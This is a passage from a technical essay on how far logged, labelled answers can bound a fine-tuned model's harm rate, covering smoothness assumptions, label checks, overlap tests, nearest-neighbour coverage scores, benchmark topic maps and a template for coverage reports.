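If L is below about 1.5, it is best to start by labeling the distant answers. Above that, labeling the closest answers lowers the bound more, because that band is seven times as large and its limit is no longer low. An evaluator who is unsure about L therefore can't assume that the answers farthest from the log need labels most.

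The labels are useful even if some of the answers are harmful. If 10 of the 200 distant answers were harmful, that band would add about 0.8 points to the bound instead of 10.

The 10,000 old labels can't show a harm rate below 1% at any value of L, but enough new labels can, without the log. If reviewers labelled 300 new answers chosen at random and found no harm, the upper limit would be 1%, with no assumption about L. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time, because one harmful answer fails it. If reviewers labelled all 2,000, they could find up to 12 harmful answers and still show a rate below 1%, and the same model would pass about four times in five.

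### Checks a reader can demand

A reader can ask for a search of the log for pairs of answers that are close together but have opposite labels. The 10,000 answers form about 50 million pairs. If a harmless answer and a fully harmful one were only 0.05 apart, L would have to be at least 20.

Such a pair could also be a labelling error. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators agreed with the original labels for 72.5% of the prompts they checked from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. So several people should relabel both texts without seeing the original labels. Any pair whose labels still differ gives a lower limit on L, but an upper limit can't be found from the log.

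Another check is to hide each logged answer's label in turn and predict it from the answer's nearest neighbour. Overall accuracy is uninformative because, in a log with 50 harmful answers, always predicting "harmless" would be right 99.5% of the time. The evaluator should report how many of those 50 have a harmless nearest neighbour within 0.1. For the old model, harmless answers with harmful neighbours roughly offset these misses. The errors no longer cancel if fine-tuning makes the missed kind of harm more common, so the evaluator should repeat the check on labelled answers from the new model. Plots with separate clusters of safe and unsafe responses, such as those in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, cannot replace this check because they give no error rate.

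The report should also show how the result changes with the radius and the embedding. At L = 0, the radius largely determines the bound. The bound is 30.4% if only answers within 0.1 count as covered, 10.5% with a radius of 0.3, and 0.5% with no limit if the distant answers' neighbours are equally safe. With a second embedding, the evaluator must estimate L again, because a distance of 0.1 may correspond to a different change in meaning.

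Rewording, layout and conversation history can affect the model's behaviour or the judge's labels, as earlier sections showed. A reader can therefore ask for human labels on enough reworded answers, reformatted answers and answers from later turns to support the claim. If rewording changes none of 100 labels, the true rate of change could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 labels with no changes.

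Evaluators can also look for evidence that the claim is false. For a fixed prompt, Nazeri and colleagues steer generation towards harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the harmful answers they find. If the judge is right about these answers, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search. If the average of these totals over the prompts in the claim is above the stated bound, the bound is wrong. A search that finds little harm does not confirm the bound. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and internal calculations.

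### Overlap when answers have many features

An evaluator who has only text can test for poor overlap by training a classifier to tell the old model's answers from the new one's. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) give the reasoning in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, which is about comparing treated and untreated people. They define strict overlap as a probability of at least η of being in each group, whatever a person's recorded features. Under this condition, no classifier can identify people's groups correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time.

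Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new answers is right 95% of the time on answers it has not seen. Strict overlap then fails for any η above 0.05. Bounding harm requires only an upper limit N on the density ratio, and a similar argument shows that N must be at least 1 / (2 × 0.05) = 10. A developer's promise that no answer would become more than five times as likely would therefore be false. Poor accuracy would prove much less, because a better classifier might succeed and because a few answers with enormous ratios hardly affect accuracy.

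D'Amour and colleagues also show why strict overlap becomes more demanding as the number of features grows. It limits the total KL divergence between the groups, and this limit depends on η but not on the number of features. For groups of equal size, the limit is

(1 − 2η) · ln((1 − η) / η),

or about 1.76 for η = 0.1. If each token of a 200-token answer counts as a feature, the average divergence per token can't exceed 0.0088, which corresponds to a typical density ratio of about 1.009. The earlier example, with a ratio of 1.05 per token, is well outside this limit.

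Dropping features makes overlap easier to achieve but, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, makes it less plausible that nothing important is missing. Overlap in a summary of the features is enough, however, if the groups differ only in that summary. This would apply if fine-tuning changed how often the assistant gives each piece of advice but not how it words that advice. The evaluator would have to show this, since fine-tuning often changes style too.

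### Nearest-neighbour scores and topic maps

Researchers who evaluate image generators use a measure called "coverage" that looks similar to the calculation in the invented case. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines it using a ball around each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image. The same method can measure how well a log covers a new model if the new model's answers replace the real images and the logged answers replace the generated ones.

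Naeem and colleagues derive the score's expected value when both sets come from the same distribution. This value depends only on k and the sizes of the sets. For 2,000 new and 10,000 logged answers, it is about 83% for k = 1 and 99.99% for k = 5. A much lower score is a sign that the models write different things.

A high score does not bound harm, because the calculation uses no harm labels and its radius adapts to the data. If every distance doubled, the score would stay the same, but the allowance L · d would double. Xiang and colleagues' distance ratio has the same weakness.

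Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (*Position*, 2025) tested this metric and eleven others on simple artificial data. They conclude that none is suitable for judging whether a model is good in absolute terms, rather than better than another model. All twelve failed a test in which two sets of points differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. They suggest that most of the metrics failed because they use Euclidean distance, in which the many matching dimensions obscure the one that differs. A wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary answer could go undetected for the same reason.

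Topic maps are even further from providing a bound. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) combined prompts from five safety benchmarks, embedded them, reduced the vectors to two dimensions and grouped the points into six clusters. GPT-4 labelled the clusters using a few prompts from each. The map shows, for example, that the GretelAI benchmark concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

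This helps find topics that a set of prompts neglects. But the map contains no answers, so it would look the same whether the model being tested refused every request or complied with all of them. Its distances can't be used in a smoothness bound either, because the compression distorts them. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that the compression loses information, and warn against applying findings about a cluster to individual prompts. They list the relationship between prompts and responses as future work.

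Counting concepts instead of topics has the same limit. *RACC* (2026) proposes six coverage criteria for sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce harmful content. The criteria measure how many safety concepts, and combinations of them, the prompts exercise inside the model. A higher score indicates a broader test, but it doesn't measure how much harm remains.

Kaur explains that a clean result on one set of prompts does not bound harm on another, because all the harm could come from prompts that are rare in the test and common in use. The evaluator therefore needs an assumption that links the two sets. Kaur also found that prompts in two well-known benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real user queries. The sample represents ordinary use, so this comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

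### What a coverage report should state

A report should begin by stating the unit it counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is therefore unknown.

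Kaur's reporting template also has entries for exact counts, the evidence threshold and the dependence between trials. A coverage claim needs several more, shown here for the invented case.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average harm per answer, on prompts from the same source as the log |
| Counts | 10,000 labelled old answers, of which 1,800 serve as neighbours and 9 of those are harmful; 2,000 unlabelled new answers |
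| Definition of "covered" | Within a Euclidean distance of 0.3, with the embedding model, its version and the exact text embedded |
| Uncovered share | 10%, counted as fully harmful |
| Smoothness | Each value of L, the reason for it and the largest value that any relabelled pair requires |
| Exceptions | Up to 2% of the new model's answers in each neighbourhood |
| Labels | Judge, instructions and error rates measured against human labels |
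| Models | Versions, system prompts, sampling settings and conversation depth |
| Upper bound with sampling error and exceptions | 14% at L = 0, 27% at L = 1, 67% at L = 5 |

The report should also give the largest L at which the company's release limit would hold. Khan and colleagues advise judging whether that value is plausible. A limit of 20% would hold up to an L of about 0.7 before accounting for sampling error and exceptions, and up to about 0.5 after. A limit of 1% would not hold at any L.
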